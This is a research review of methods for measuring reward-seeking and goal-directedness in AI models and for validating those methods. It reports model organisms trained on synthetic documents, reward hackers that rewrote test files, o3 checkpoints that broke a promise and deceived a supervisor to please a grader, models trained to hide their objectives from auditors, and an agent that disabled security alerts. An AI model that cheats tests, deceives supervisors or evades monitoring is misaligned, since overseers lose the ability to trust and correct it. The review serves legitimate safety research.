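| Organism trained to please | Names its target when asked | Acts for its target in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 99% | 67% |
| Users | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

In the first version of the measure, the documents described only one authority's preference, and the score was how much a model's coding style changed when that preference was reversed. Every model changed its style by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, although the model trained to favour leadership should have changed most after documents about leadership.

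The reason for the failure was visible in the organisms' written reasoning. After training on documents about a European regulation that favoured comprehensions, the leadership organism reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. In the simple model above, an organism with a weight of 3 for leadership and 0 for everyone else would show a shift of 6 whichever authority the documents described, as long as it inferred leadership's wishes from that authority's.

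The researchers could see this failure because they already knew the organisms' targets. It would have been easy to miss in a model with an unknown target. If someone had tested such a model only with documents about the grader, a large shift would have looked like reward-seeking, even if the model cared only about its users and treated the grader's taste as a clue to theirs.

### What the contrastive version recovered

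The contrastive version leaves less room for such inferences, because the documents state the conflicting preferences of both authorities. On 100 short Python tasks, each of the three organisms favoured its target's preference on all three choices of style. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the grader organism wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader preferred them than if users did. The leadership and user organisms are more informative, because a faulty measure that always identified the grader as the target would still be correct for the grader organism.

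Højmark and colleagues also used three more complicated settings: ordinary programming exercises in a sandbox, coding tasks combined with a moral dilemma, and tasks that the model could finish only by breaking a promise. Three organisms, four settings and three rival authorities for each target gave 36 average gaps, 33 of which favoured the target. The other three were the user organism's gaps against the grader in the more complicated settings, which ranged from −0.1 to −0.5.

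The researchers attribute these exceptions to the user organism. They point out that the original GPT-OSS-120B already leaned towards the grader, that its earlier training had taught it to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests, and that the user organism was the least consistent in naming its target. In earlier trials, more varied training data had also moved the gap towards users. These explanations are plausible, but the user organism acted for its target in 39 of the 54 new scenarios, compared with 36 for the grader organism and 38 for the leadership organism. It was therefore weaker only in its answers about itself, and the experiment does not show whether the organism or the measure was at fault. The change from the original model is more reassuring, since training the user organism moved the gap towards users in all four settings.

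The document training also instils beliefs unevenly. After training on documents that set leadership against EU law, the leadership organism correctly reported EU law's preference only 27% of the time, but almost always reported leadership's correctly. Training on the EU documents alone raised the figure to 100%, so the documents themselves were not the problem. When the researchers classified a fresh set of answers about EU law, the organism had swapped the two preferences in 33% of cases. In another 18%, it had recalled both but still answered with leadership's preference. Favouring a target evidently affects which beliefs an organism reports. This matters little if the aim is only to identify the target, but a larger gap may reflect better recall of an authority's wishes as well as a greater weight on them.

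### Two measures that pass the same kind of test

Højmark and colleagues also tried the simpler method of stating the authorities' preferences in the prompt. To check it, they made organisms by prompting alone, telling checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of its training) that their only objective was to maximise the grader's reward, or the satisfaction of users or leadership, "at all costs". The prompt method recovered the right target for every organism, with gaps mostly above 90 percentage points. This was an easy test, since a model that follows instructions only has to combine, for example, an instruction to please the grader with a statement that the grader likes double quotes.

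The checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused training run, with no safety training, in the lineage of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Without instructions about whom to please, both an early and a late checkpoint favoured the grader, but the prompt method did not show that the late one favoured it more. The early checkpoint had the larger gaps when the preferences were in the system prompt. When they were in the user's message, the late checkpoint had a larger gap against users (69 points, compared with 56) and about the same gap against leadership (48, compared with 50). The fine-tuning method, by contrast, showed a clear rise over training in how much the model favoured the grader.

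Both measures passed their tests on model organisms but disagreed about the models of interest. Højmark and colleagues trust the fine-tuning method, partly because they expected reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking. That reason alone would be circular, but they have others. Late checkpoints reason more about whether someone is testing them, and the late checkpoint follows instructions less reliably in general, which would shrink its gaps. The prompt method was also unstable on GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. With the preferences in the user's message, the average gaps were 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour. Adding a short label that hinted at a hidden bug changed them to 9 and 5 points against the grader.

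These are good reasons to distrust the prompt method, but they don't show that the fine-tuning method ranks the checkpoints correctly. The tests on the organisms don't show this either, because each organism had a different target. No test used several organisms that pursued the same target with different known strengths, so there is no evidence that a gap of 6 means twice as much reward-seeking as a gap of 3.

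### Reward hackers and o3 checkpoints

For a test closer to real training, Højmark and colleagues used two models from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation. Redwood had trained GPT-OSS-120B and the open model Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that rewarded only passing the tests, and both had learned to cheat by rewriting the test files. The measurement used the same documents as before, which don't mention this kind of cheating. On the short Python tasks, the mean shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

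The evidence from the reward hackers is stronger than that from the organisms in one respect, because the reward hackers came from outside. Højmark and colleagues had abandoned the first version of their measure because it failed on organisms, so they designed the contrastive version partly to succeed on them. Redwood's staff also had the impression that GPT-OSS-120B had taken to reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5, which matches the order of the gaps. The evidence is weaker in another respect, because Redwood knew only that the models cheat. A model can learn a narrow trick with test files without aiming to satisfy graders in general, so nobody knew beforehand how large the gaps should be.

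The method was applied mainly to four checkpoints of the o3 run. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against all three other authorities, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks and in the promise setting, but mixed on the moral dilemmas and the ordinary programming exercises. Under the simple model, a growing gap could mean that the grader gained weight or that the other authority lost some. The growth against EU law favours the first explanation, because that law was a fictional rule on code style and presumably had little weight to lose.

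Better recall might also produce a rising gap, because the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions the documents' content more often than the early checkpoint's. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only outputs whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The average gap still rose against every rival. But on ten of the evaluations, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs, so the control uses very little data from that checkpoint.

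The most striking result comes from the promise setting, which tests honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to complete its task, and a supervisor grants access only if the model promises never to use it. The new documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, and log-odds gaps calculated from the rounded rates.

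| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

After the document training, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as before, so the documents did not teach it to lie. But it mostly kept the promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under both beliefs, perhaps because all the documents draw attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying a report to a regulator, also showed a small gap between the two beliefs for the early checkpoint and a large gap for the late one.

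This experiment set the grader only against leadership, so it doesn't rule out the kind of inference that defeated the first version of the measure. A model that cares mainly about its users, whom these documents leave out, might follow the grader because it takes the grader's standards as better evidence of what users want than the standards of distant executives. The experiments on coding style address this by also setting the grader directly against users, and the average gap rose in that comparison too. The honesty experiment needs the same comparison, as well as one between users and leadership to check whether the late checkpoint has simply become more responsive to such documents in general. Some of the model's written reasoning supports the researchers' interpretation. In one run, which they describe as cherry-picked, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats broken promises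 as failures, noted that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and decided to deceive the supervisor.

Even a correct measurement of reward-seeking would not identify the underlying motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes similar motives, such as wanting each individual action to be reinforced or wanting to be deployed regardless of reward. A model that wanted to be deployed and believed that graders decide which models are deployed would also side with the grader in these experiments.

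Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the organisms provide only limited evidence. They made the organisms with a relatively small amount of supervised fine-tuning, which they think probably instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences. Detecting those patterns may therefore differ from detecting a drive that developed over a long training run. They also had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the results became reliable. If a new model shows no gap, it could be because the model doesn't seek reward or because the documents didn't work. The rise over training comes from a single run of one model family.

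The method also depends on the model accepting false documents as true. A search of about 80,000 outputs found only one that raised the possibility that the information about graders was a red herring, but such a search misses any doubts the model doesn't write down. In the comments on the forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a team member thought that training on fake documents might stop working on more capable models, because their more coherent picture of the world would make false information stand out.

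### Finding an objective that nobody has named

The contrastive measure compares authorities that the experimenter has listed in advance. An auditor has the harder task of finding out what a model pursues. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four human teams to investigate it. Three of the teams found the objective. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the model exploited biases in reward models, which score answers during training, while concealing that it did so. Its training had given it 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, for instance that they give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate.

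Researchers have since turned such audits into standard tests for automated tools. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares how strongly a model favours each next token before and after fine-tuning. When applied to the model with 52 false beliefs, it picked out tokens such as "chocolate". On Spanish text it picked out colours, which matched a false belief about Spanish answers.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which uses a helper model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.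 Tools that read the models' activations helped much less.

Success depended heavily on whether the researchers had instilled the behaviour with documents that described it or with sample conversations that demonstrated it. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, but brought only modest gains on those trained on conversations. An auditing tool's success rate therefore depends partly on the models used to test it.

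Some of the organisms may also not clearly have the trait they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models, using criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. When an auditor fails to find a behaviour, the reason may be that the model seldom shows it.

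One way to learn a model's objective is to ask the model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit plain factual errors, then gave them objectives and told them to keep these hidden. When asked, the models almost always admitted to having a hidden objective, while models without the training never did. But the objectives were in the prompt, where the models could read them, and an objective learned during training may be harder for a model to report.

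All of these audits test whether someone can find a model's goal, but none tests a measure of how strongly the model pursues it. An auditor who correctly guesses "flattery" gets the same credit whether the model flatters in every answer or in half of them.

### Whether fine-tuned organisms are too easy

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that researchers can often tell what a fine-tuned model learned without giving it any text related to its training. They ran 10,000 random passages through the original and fine-tuned versions of each model and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words they decoded from this difference included "culinary". When they amplified the difference and added it to the model's activations,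 the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues then gave this information to an AI investigator, which identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 organisms. An investigator that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a model whose training examples all concern baking can lower its errors by representing baking all the time. Removing the difference made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text.

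A tool that succeeds on such an organism may only be detecting this constant signal. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), for example, researchers planted three objectives in two models. One objective was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Their method ranked an internal feature for the planted objective first in all six cases. But they had collected the activations from transcripts in which the model was already pursuing the objective, so the dessert's name was in the text. A real hidden objective might influence many kinds of answer without appearing in the text.

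Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training, as long as the organism still learns its objective. When half the training text was unrelated, their investigator's average grade never exceeded the grade for identifying only the general subject. The mixing sometimes also weakened the false beliefs the organism was supposed to have.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, agree that training methods affect the results, but they advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily. This conflicts less with Minder and colleagues' advice than it seems to, because Minder and colleagues tested ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues worry mainly that fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities. They tested 19 organisms with planted quirks using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words.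 The logit lens revealed more about organisms that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Unrealistic training can therefore make an organism either easier or harder to interpret, depending on the tool.

Højmark and colleagues' measure of reward-seeking uses only behaviour, so these traces in the activations don't directly reveal the answer. But their model organisms learned from reasoning that states the target openly, and they produced similar reasoning during the tests. One wrote that its aim was to maximise its score from automated graders. A model that seeks reward without putting it into words might recall the documents less readily and show a smaller gap.

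The measure also relies on narrow fine-tuning. To make the beliefs more prominent, Højmark and colleagues left out the unrelated text that earlier versions of the document method included. Graders and coding style are probably far more salient to the resulting models than to the originals. Both copies receive equally narrow training, so this should not by itself favour one authority. But the gap shows how a model behaves when the authorities' wishes are unusually prominent, and the same model might take them into account less in ordinary use.

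Wang and colleagues' remedy would make a stricter test possible. They average an organism's weights with those of the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original + q × organism

Setting q = 1 gives the full organism, and q = 0 gives the original model. They use intermediate values to keep the trained behaviour while restoring general abilities. The same procedure could produce a series of grader organisms at, say, q = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If each one acted for the grader more often than the one before in the workspace scenarios, the log-odds gap should rise in the same order.

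## Ground truth or circular benchmark

A series of organisms like this would test the log-odds gap because the workspace scenarios rank the organisms without using it. Economists needed a similarly independent standard to check whether their usual methods of estimating the effect of job training were reliable. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) compared estimates from those methods with the results of a randomised trial.

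The trial, called the National Supported Work Demonstration, ran at ten American sites in the mid-1970s. It guaranteed a job for 9 to 18 months to women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. Administrators randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group that received nothing. Because only chance separated the groups, they would have earned about the same without the programme, so the later difference in their earnings estimates its effect. This estimate doesn't depend on a theory of what determines wages or who signs up for training. In 1982 dollars, the programme raised women's earnings by $851 in 1979 and men's by $886 in 1978.

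LaLonde then set the control group aside and, as an economist without a trial would have done, compared the trainees with people from national surveys and adjusted for the differences. The estimates for men ranged from −$15,578 to $1,714. Few economists would have believed the lowest figure, which came from a raw comparison with men who earned far more to begin with. But adjusting for all the available background information still gave estimates from −$1,228 to $1,466, depending on the comparison group.

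One estimate for women is more worrying because it passed the same checks as the trial but was about $2,100 too high. The comparison group closely resembled the trainees in schooling, race and earlier earnings, and different statistical procedures gave similar answers. Another estimate, $870, was within $19 of the trial's figure, but only by luck, because its comparison group had earlier earnings about $1,500 higher than the trainees'.

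The trial has limits too. The standard error of the men's figure was $476, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, report an estimate of $1,794 for a subgroup of the same men, more than twice LaLonde's figure. The modern methods they tried on that subgroup's data agreed with one another once the comparison was restricted to people who resembled the trainees, but generally failed placebo tests. These tests estimate the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training, when the right answer is zero.

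### A trial for goals

Researchers could copy the random assignment. For example, they could take 20 identical untrained networks, train ten chosen at random to reach the coin, and train the other ten to reach the right-hand end, using levels where the coin is somewhere else. Someone who didn't know how each network was trained would then use the measure to sort them into two groups of ten. A person guessing would sort all 20 correctly once in 184,756 attempts on average. Like LaLonde's trial, this test needs no assumption about how agents make mistakes.

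Goal-directedness is harder to benchmark than earnings because nobody can count it the way they can add up a person's dollars. The difference in earnings between the two groups is exactly what the economists' methods try to estimate. The sorting test would show that a measure detects which objective an agent was trained on, but not that 0.9 is the right score for any agent.

Researchers could at most hope to rank the networks by goal-directedness. They could train some networks for longer than others and expect the scores to rise with training. Even this assumes that more training makes a network pursue its objective more strongly, when it might only make the network more skilled.

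### Known answers that mislead

With simulated data, an experimenter knows the right answer, but the way the data were generated can also reveal it to the method being tested. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found this problem in research on causal discovery, which tries to infer from data which variables cause others. Researchers often test causal discovery algorithms on simulated networks in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise.

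For example, let A cause B and B cause C, with each effect equal to 1.5 times its cause plus noise. If A and both noise terms have a variance of 1, the variance of B is 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and the variance of C is 1.5² × 3.25 + 1, or about 8.3. Variance increases along the chain, so sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance recovers their causal order.

Reisach and colleagues call the agreement between these two orders varsortability. A value of 1 means that variance rises along every causal path, and 0.5 means that variance gives no clue to the causal order. The average was above 0.94 in their simulations, which used typical settings. A simple program that sorted the variables by variance and then ran a regression did as well as two leading algorithms. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, the leading algorithms no longer recovered the true networks.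 In a set of real protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57.

Rescaling doesn't remove every clue to a chain's direction. In the example, the correlation rises from 0.83 between A and B to 0.94 between B and C, and rescaling changes neither value. Reisach and colleagues found that a rule based on this rise could guess the direction of simulated chains better than chance.

Nobody had put these patterns into the simulations on purpose. The self-loops in Xu and Rivera's random worlds had a similar effect, since counting them recovered most of the labels. Xu and Rivera treated a classifier's success on new data as preliminary evidence that it had captured goal-directedness. But if the new data come from the same kind of source, success shows only that the classifier found a stable pattern, which could be an accident of the simulation, like rising variance. Reisach and colleagues recommend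 including a crude baseline, such as sorting by variance, in every benchmark. For goal-directedness, the baseline could be a count of self-loops or the agent's average reward.

### The inverse crime

Circularity is more direct when a researcher uses the same model to produce the data and to interpret them. Researchers who study inverse problems, such as locating an object from the waves it reflects, call this an inverse crime. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who wanted the program that generates test data to have "no connection" to the program under test.

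The test of MEG on optimal policies in CliffWorld is close to circular. An optimal policy is the limit of MEG's soft-optimal policies. When only one policy is optimal, a theorem guarantees that it gets the maximum score for its true reward, so the experiment could hardly have given a bad result.

*AdjointFlow* (2026) shows how to avoid the problem. The researchers trained a program to reconstruct hidden structures from scattered waves, using data from one numerical scheme. They also tested it on data from less accurate schemes, which changed the simulated measurements by up to 10%. The noisy agents in CliffWorld tested MEG in a similar way, because their mistakes did not follow MEG's formula. The score for the true reward fell sharply with those agents.

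Wirgin defends the inverse crime up to a point, with the example of locating a flat mirror from a reflected wave. One measurement fixes the mirror's position only up to a whole number of half-wavelengths. At a wavelength of 2 cm, a mirror at 0.4 cm gives the same reading as one at 1.4 or 2.4 cm. A researcher who generates and interprets the data with the same equation will find all these positions and learn that one measurement isn't enough. A second measurement at a wavelength of 3 cm would allow 0.4, 1.9 and 3.4 cm, which leaves 0.4 cm as the only position below 3 cm that fits both.

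So a method can fail even on data made to suit it, and such a failure can reveal faults in the program. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of a medical imaging technique, treats a same-model test as a first check for these faults, to be followed by a test with an independent model. The CliffWorld experiments likewise revealed that the search for a utility function had stopped before reaching the maximum.

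Wirgin also points out that an unconnected model can produce large errors. If the true relation is d = p + 0.2p² and the analyst assumes d = p, a true p of 0.5 is estimated as 0.55. A defender of MEG could argue that its low scores for the noisy agents are errors of this kind. But nobody knows what pattern of mistakes a trained network or a language model will make, so anyone who uses MEG on such systems has to expect a mismatch.

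### Simulated agents as a check and as counterexamples

Psychologists who fit models to people's choices commit the inverse crime deliberately, as a preliminary check. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise researchers to generate artificial choices from their models before they analyse real ones. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes parameter recovery, in which researchers fit a model to real people's responses, simulate new responses with the fitted values, fit the model to the simulated responses and compare the two sets of values. If the values differ widely, the researchers can't trust the values they estimate for a person.

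Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* generated 1,250 datasets from each of four models of how people judge durations, fitted all four models to each dataset, and counted how often each one fitted best. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, the same procedure identified the right model in 104 of 120 cases for one model and 101 of 120 for the other, so it was wrong about 15% of the time even though one of the candidates had generated the data.

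Researchers could test MEG the same way, by simulating soft-optimal agents with known utility functions and values of β and recording how often the right utility function scores highest. This would show how much observed behaviour MEG needs to distinguish two similar goals, and how often the neural-network search finds the right one. It wouldn't show that real agents are soft-optimal.

Wilson and Collins also insist that competing models should not be strawmen. In their main example, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out 20% of the time and one that pays out 80%. One model describes a reward-seeker who uses the soft-optimal rule. The competing models include one of a person who chooses at random but with a bias toward one machine, and one of a person who tends to repeat earlier choices.

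MEG compares a goal's predictions only with unbiased guessing. In one example, a mouse always goes right, and the cheese is on the right 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 nats for the goal of getting cheese, but a guesser that always predicts "right" gains 0.69 nats over chance, the maximum possible. Including this guesser in the comparison would show that habit explains the mouse's behaviour better than the goal of getting cheese does.

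Simulated agents are most persuasive as counterexamples. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) examines a test that psychologists use to tell whether people and animals plan. The subject chooses left or right. Each choice usually leads to the room on that side but sometimes to the other, and either room may contain a reward. Suppose the subject chooses left, ends up in the right-hand room and finds a reward. A simple learner then chooses left again because that choice was rewarded, while a planner chooses right because it usually leads to the room where the reward was.

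Akam and colleagues simulated agents that did not plan but had learned habits tied to the latest outcome, such as "after a reward in the right-hand room, choose right". These agents switched just as a planner would, and so passed the test. Such habits are a particular concern when subjects have practised the task for a long time.

If an agent programmed without any procedure for planning passes a test for planning, that one agent is enough to show that a subject can pass without planning, even if real animals don't work this way. When simulated planners pass the test, the result is little evidence about real subjects unless those subjects resemble the simulations. Agents built to have or lack a goal are therefore more useful for finding faults in a measure than for validating it.

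### Whether goals can have a standard

When a measure failed to recover their organisms' targets, Højmark and colleagues replaced the measure. In practice, they treated a planted disposition as a standard for judging measures.

The best reply is that a miss can have causes other than a faulty measure. The training may not have instilled the disposition, and Højmark and colleagues gave this explanation for the user organism's apparent preference for the grader. They also say the measurement works only if the model's concept of a grader matches the one in the synthetic documents. If researchers choose among these explanations after seeing the result, no result can count against the measure.

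Researchers can avoid this by using other evidence to decide beforehand which organisms have the disposition. With that safeguard, the position seems right. If a measure misses a disposition that other evidence has confirmed, it is wrong about that agent, whatever one thinks goals are.

Rajcic and Søgaard would deny that the other evidence can settle the matter, because they think goal-directedness depends on the framework an observer brings to a system. Their paper contrasts the goal of winning a tennis match with the goals of winning it by a certain margin or in less than a certain time. However precisely somebody states a goal, a more detailed one may fit the same behaviour. Developers who trained a program to win matches could not then say which of these goals a benchmark should treat as correct.

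But the same could be said of LaLonde's trial. Its answer applies to certain men in a certain year, is measured in 1982 dollars, and changed when researchers looked at a subgroup. Even with all this specified, an estimate of −$15,578 is still wrong. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a stated range of inputs. The tennis example also suggests a test. Developers could reward one player for winning and another for winning by a wide margin, then check whether a measure distinguishes them in matches where playing for a wide margin risks defeat.

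Rajcic and Søgaard might accept such a test, since they are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. The experiments on agents with known objectives don't contradict their remaining claim, that no agent can establish 0.9 as the correct score independently of the observer's choices.

They would rather watch agents interact in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without attributing goals to the agents. But somebody would have to define persistence and check that the simulation measures it, so this approach needs a standard as much as MEG does. They also acknowledge that the results would lose relevance as people found new uses for AI agents.

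In Dennett's view, having a goal means behaving in ways that can be predicted by assuming one has it. This suggests that researchers could test a measure without planting objectives in agents, by checking whether the goals it scores highest predict behaviour in new situations.

The agent in the corridor, which goes right 95% of the time, shows how this would work. Suppose the "coin" and "right" models are fitted on levels where the coin is always on the right, then tested unchanged on levels where it is placed at random. "Right" still gains 0.49 nats over guessing. "Coin" does equally well on half the levels, but on the other half it gives the agent's usual move a probability of 5%, so its average falls to 0.83 nats below guessing. MEG would refit β on the new levels and give "coin" a score of 0, which would hide how badly the original model predicted the agent's moves.

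Predicting behaviour in new situations is a strong test of any behavioural measure, but its value depends on which situations a researcher tries. Someone who assumed that Akam's agents were planners would predict their behaviour well until the usual routes to the two rooms changed. The agents would then follow their old habits, and the predictions would fail. LaLonde's misleading comparison likewise passed every check that the survey data allowed. Agents with known objectives help researchers choose the situations, because their makers know which goals would have produced the same behaviour in training. But some of the most important situations, such as those where nobody is supervising a powerful system, are too dangerous to create as a test.

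Another objection draws on Shea's view that people impose purposes on AI agents. On this view, a planted objective shows what the developers wanted, so a benchmark built on it might seem to tell us about the developers rather than the system.

The reply is that MEG, GD and the log-odds gap all concern how far an outcome or an authority shapes behaviour, and an imposed purpose can shape it as thoroughly as any other. But Shea thinks AI systems could develop purposes of their own. If they did, success with imposed objectives would be weaker evidence that a measure works, because the new purposes would have arisen differently.

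### Four conditions for an informative test

These cases suggest that an agent's makers should install its objective without using the measure's own model of behaviour. Using that model would make the test circular, a mistake known as the inverse crime. Researchers should also confirm, with evidence from outside the measure, that the objective took hold. Otherwise, when the measure fails to detect the objective, they can't tell whether the measure is at fault or the agent never acquired it.

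The test should include agents that lack the objective, because otherwise a measure that returned 0.9 for every agent would pass. These agents serve the same purpose as the earnings from before the training, where the right answer was zero.

Finally, the measure must have had a real chance of failing. It had no chance of failing if a theorem guaranteed the result, and little if a shortcut such as sorting by variance would have done as well. It also had little chance of failing if the researchers could blame every bad result on the agent.

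| Study | Installed without the measure's model of behaviour? | Separate evidence that it took hold? | Agents without the objective? | Could the measure have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues, CliffWorld | No for optimal policies, yes for noisy ones | Yes, by computation | Partly: nearly random policies, but none with another goal | Partly: on noisy policies and in the search for a utility |
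| Orseau and colleagues, balloons | Partly: the researchers chose the paths by hand | No: the path is the only evidence | Yes: circling and random paths | Partly: the paths were illustrations |
| Xu and Rivera, random worlds and Taxi | No in random worlds, yes in Taxi | Yes in random worlds, partly in Taxi | Yes: random and altered policies | Yes, and in Taxi it largely did |
| Everitt and colleagues, block towers | Yes, by prompt | Partly: tests of persistence gave similar rankings | Partly: a discouraged model | Yes |
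| Arghal and colleagues, text grids | Yes, by prompt | Partly: moves still led to the goal on altered grids | No | Partly: no baseline for chance agreement |
| Højmark and colleagues, organisms | Yes, by fine-tuning | Yes: stated aims and choices in new scenarios | Yes: organisms with other targets | Yes, and the first version did |

Some of these entries are debatable, such as the classification of Everitt and colleagues' "why bother" model as partly lacking the objective. Højmark and colleagues' study comes closest to meeting all four conditions, though it doesn't test strength. A new set of organisms, made by another team and scored by people who didn't know the targets, would be a stricter test.

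Several of the gaps would take little work to fill. In CliffWorld, researchers could score agents computed for a different reward and scripted agents that follow a fixed route. In the text grids, they could tell the model to reach a different square and check whether moves that look like mistakes for the original goal still seem reasonable given the decoded map.

For the block towers, Everitt and colleagues could ask a model for any tower, or for the shortest one. In the earlier example with five blocks, random pairs average 15.0 cm, the tallest pairs 17.5 cm and the shortest 12.5 cm. A model that could measure perfectly but whose objective didn't involve height should have a GD near 0 for the goal of building the tallest tower. One whose objective was to build the shortest tower should have a GD of (12.5 − 15.0) / (17.5 − 15.0) = −1. If either scored well above its expected value, GD would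 probably be at fault.

The separate evidence that an objective took hold doesn't have to be perfect, so long as it goes wrong for different reasons than the measure being tested. Gathering that evidence is itself a way of measuring goals, so requiring every such method to be confirmed by another would lead to a regress. Højmark and colleagues' workspace scenarios didn't rely on training with synthetic documents, so the belief transfer that invalidated their first measure could not have produced the scenario results. In LaLonde's trial, many participants missed their follow-up interviews, which could have biased the results, but that problem was unrelated to the economists' formulas.

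### Behaviour in deployment as a standard

A model's behavior with real users provides a standard that doesn't depend on planted objectives. Developers can score the model before release and compare the score with that behavior. OpenAI describes such a comparison in a 2026 account of how it measures alignment. The models in question did a lot of "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the story of the scenario. They respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases.

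OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is testing it. Its experiments suggest that part of the explanation is what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might push past a warning if it thought the warning was an obstacle in a test of persistence.

Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so a test can rank models usefully even if its scores are wrong. Suppose three models respect warnings in 60%, 70% and 80% of test cases, and in 75%, 85% and 92% of production cases. A developer could use the test to choose between them but not to predict how often any of them would ignore a warning. The same may be true of measures of goal-directedness, whose scores have no agreed unit.

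Developers can also make the test more like production. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers forecast how often a model would misbehave once released. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent, the forecast was more accurate than the rate from earlier production in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than an estimate from prompts chosen to be challenging in all 4. In the simulation, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as they did in production, which was not true of traditional tests. For tasks that involve tools, OpenAI has another language model invent the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in these can still reveal that the setting is artificial.

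Like LaLonde's trial, deployment provides a benchmark that doesn't depend on the measure under test. But it is messier than a trial. Users and tasks change from one model to the next, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards block actions that would have shown what a model was trying to do. Rare failures may not appear for a long time. OpenAI therefore also uses AI auditors that alter tasks and environments to find failures. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones.

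Production records also show what a model did but not what goal it was pursuing. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent misread this as covering monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A count of disabled alerts would treat this agent the same as one that wanted to escape monitoring. To tell the two apart, someone would have to vary the instruction and see whether the agent left the alerts on.

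OpenAI's comparison concerned warnings, and nobody appears to have published a similar one for MEG or GD. Researchers could measure each model's GD on a set of tasks before release, then check whether the models with higher scores used a larger share of their ability on real work. Estimating what each model could have done would be difficult, because real projects seldom divide into subtasks as neatly as building a tower of blocks does.
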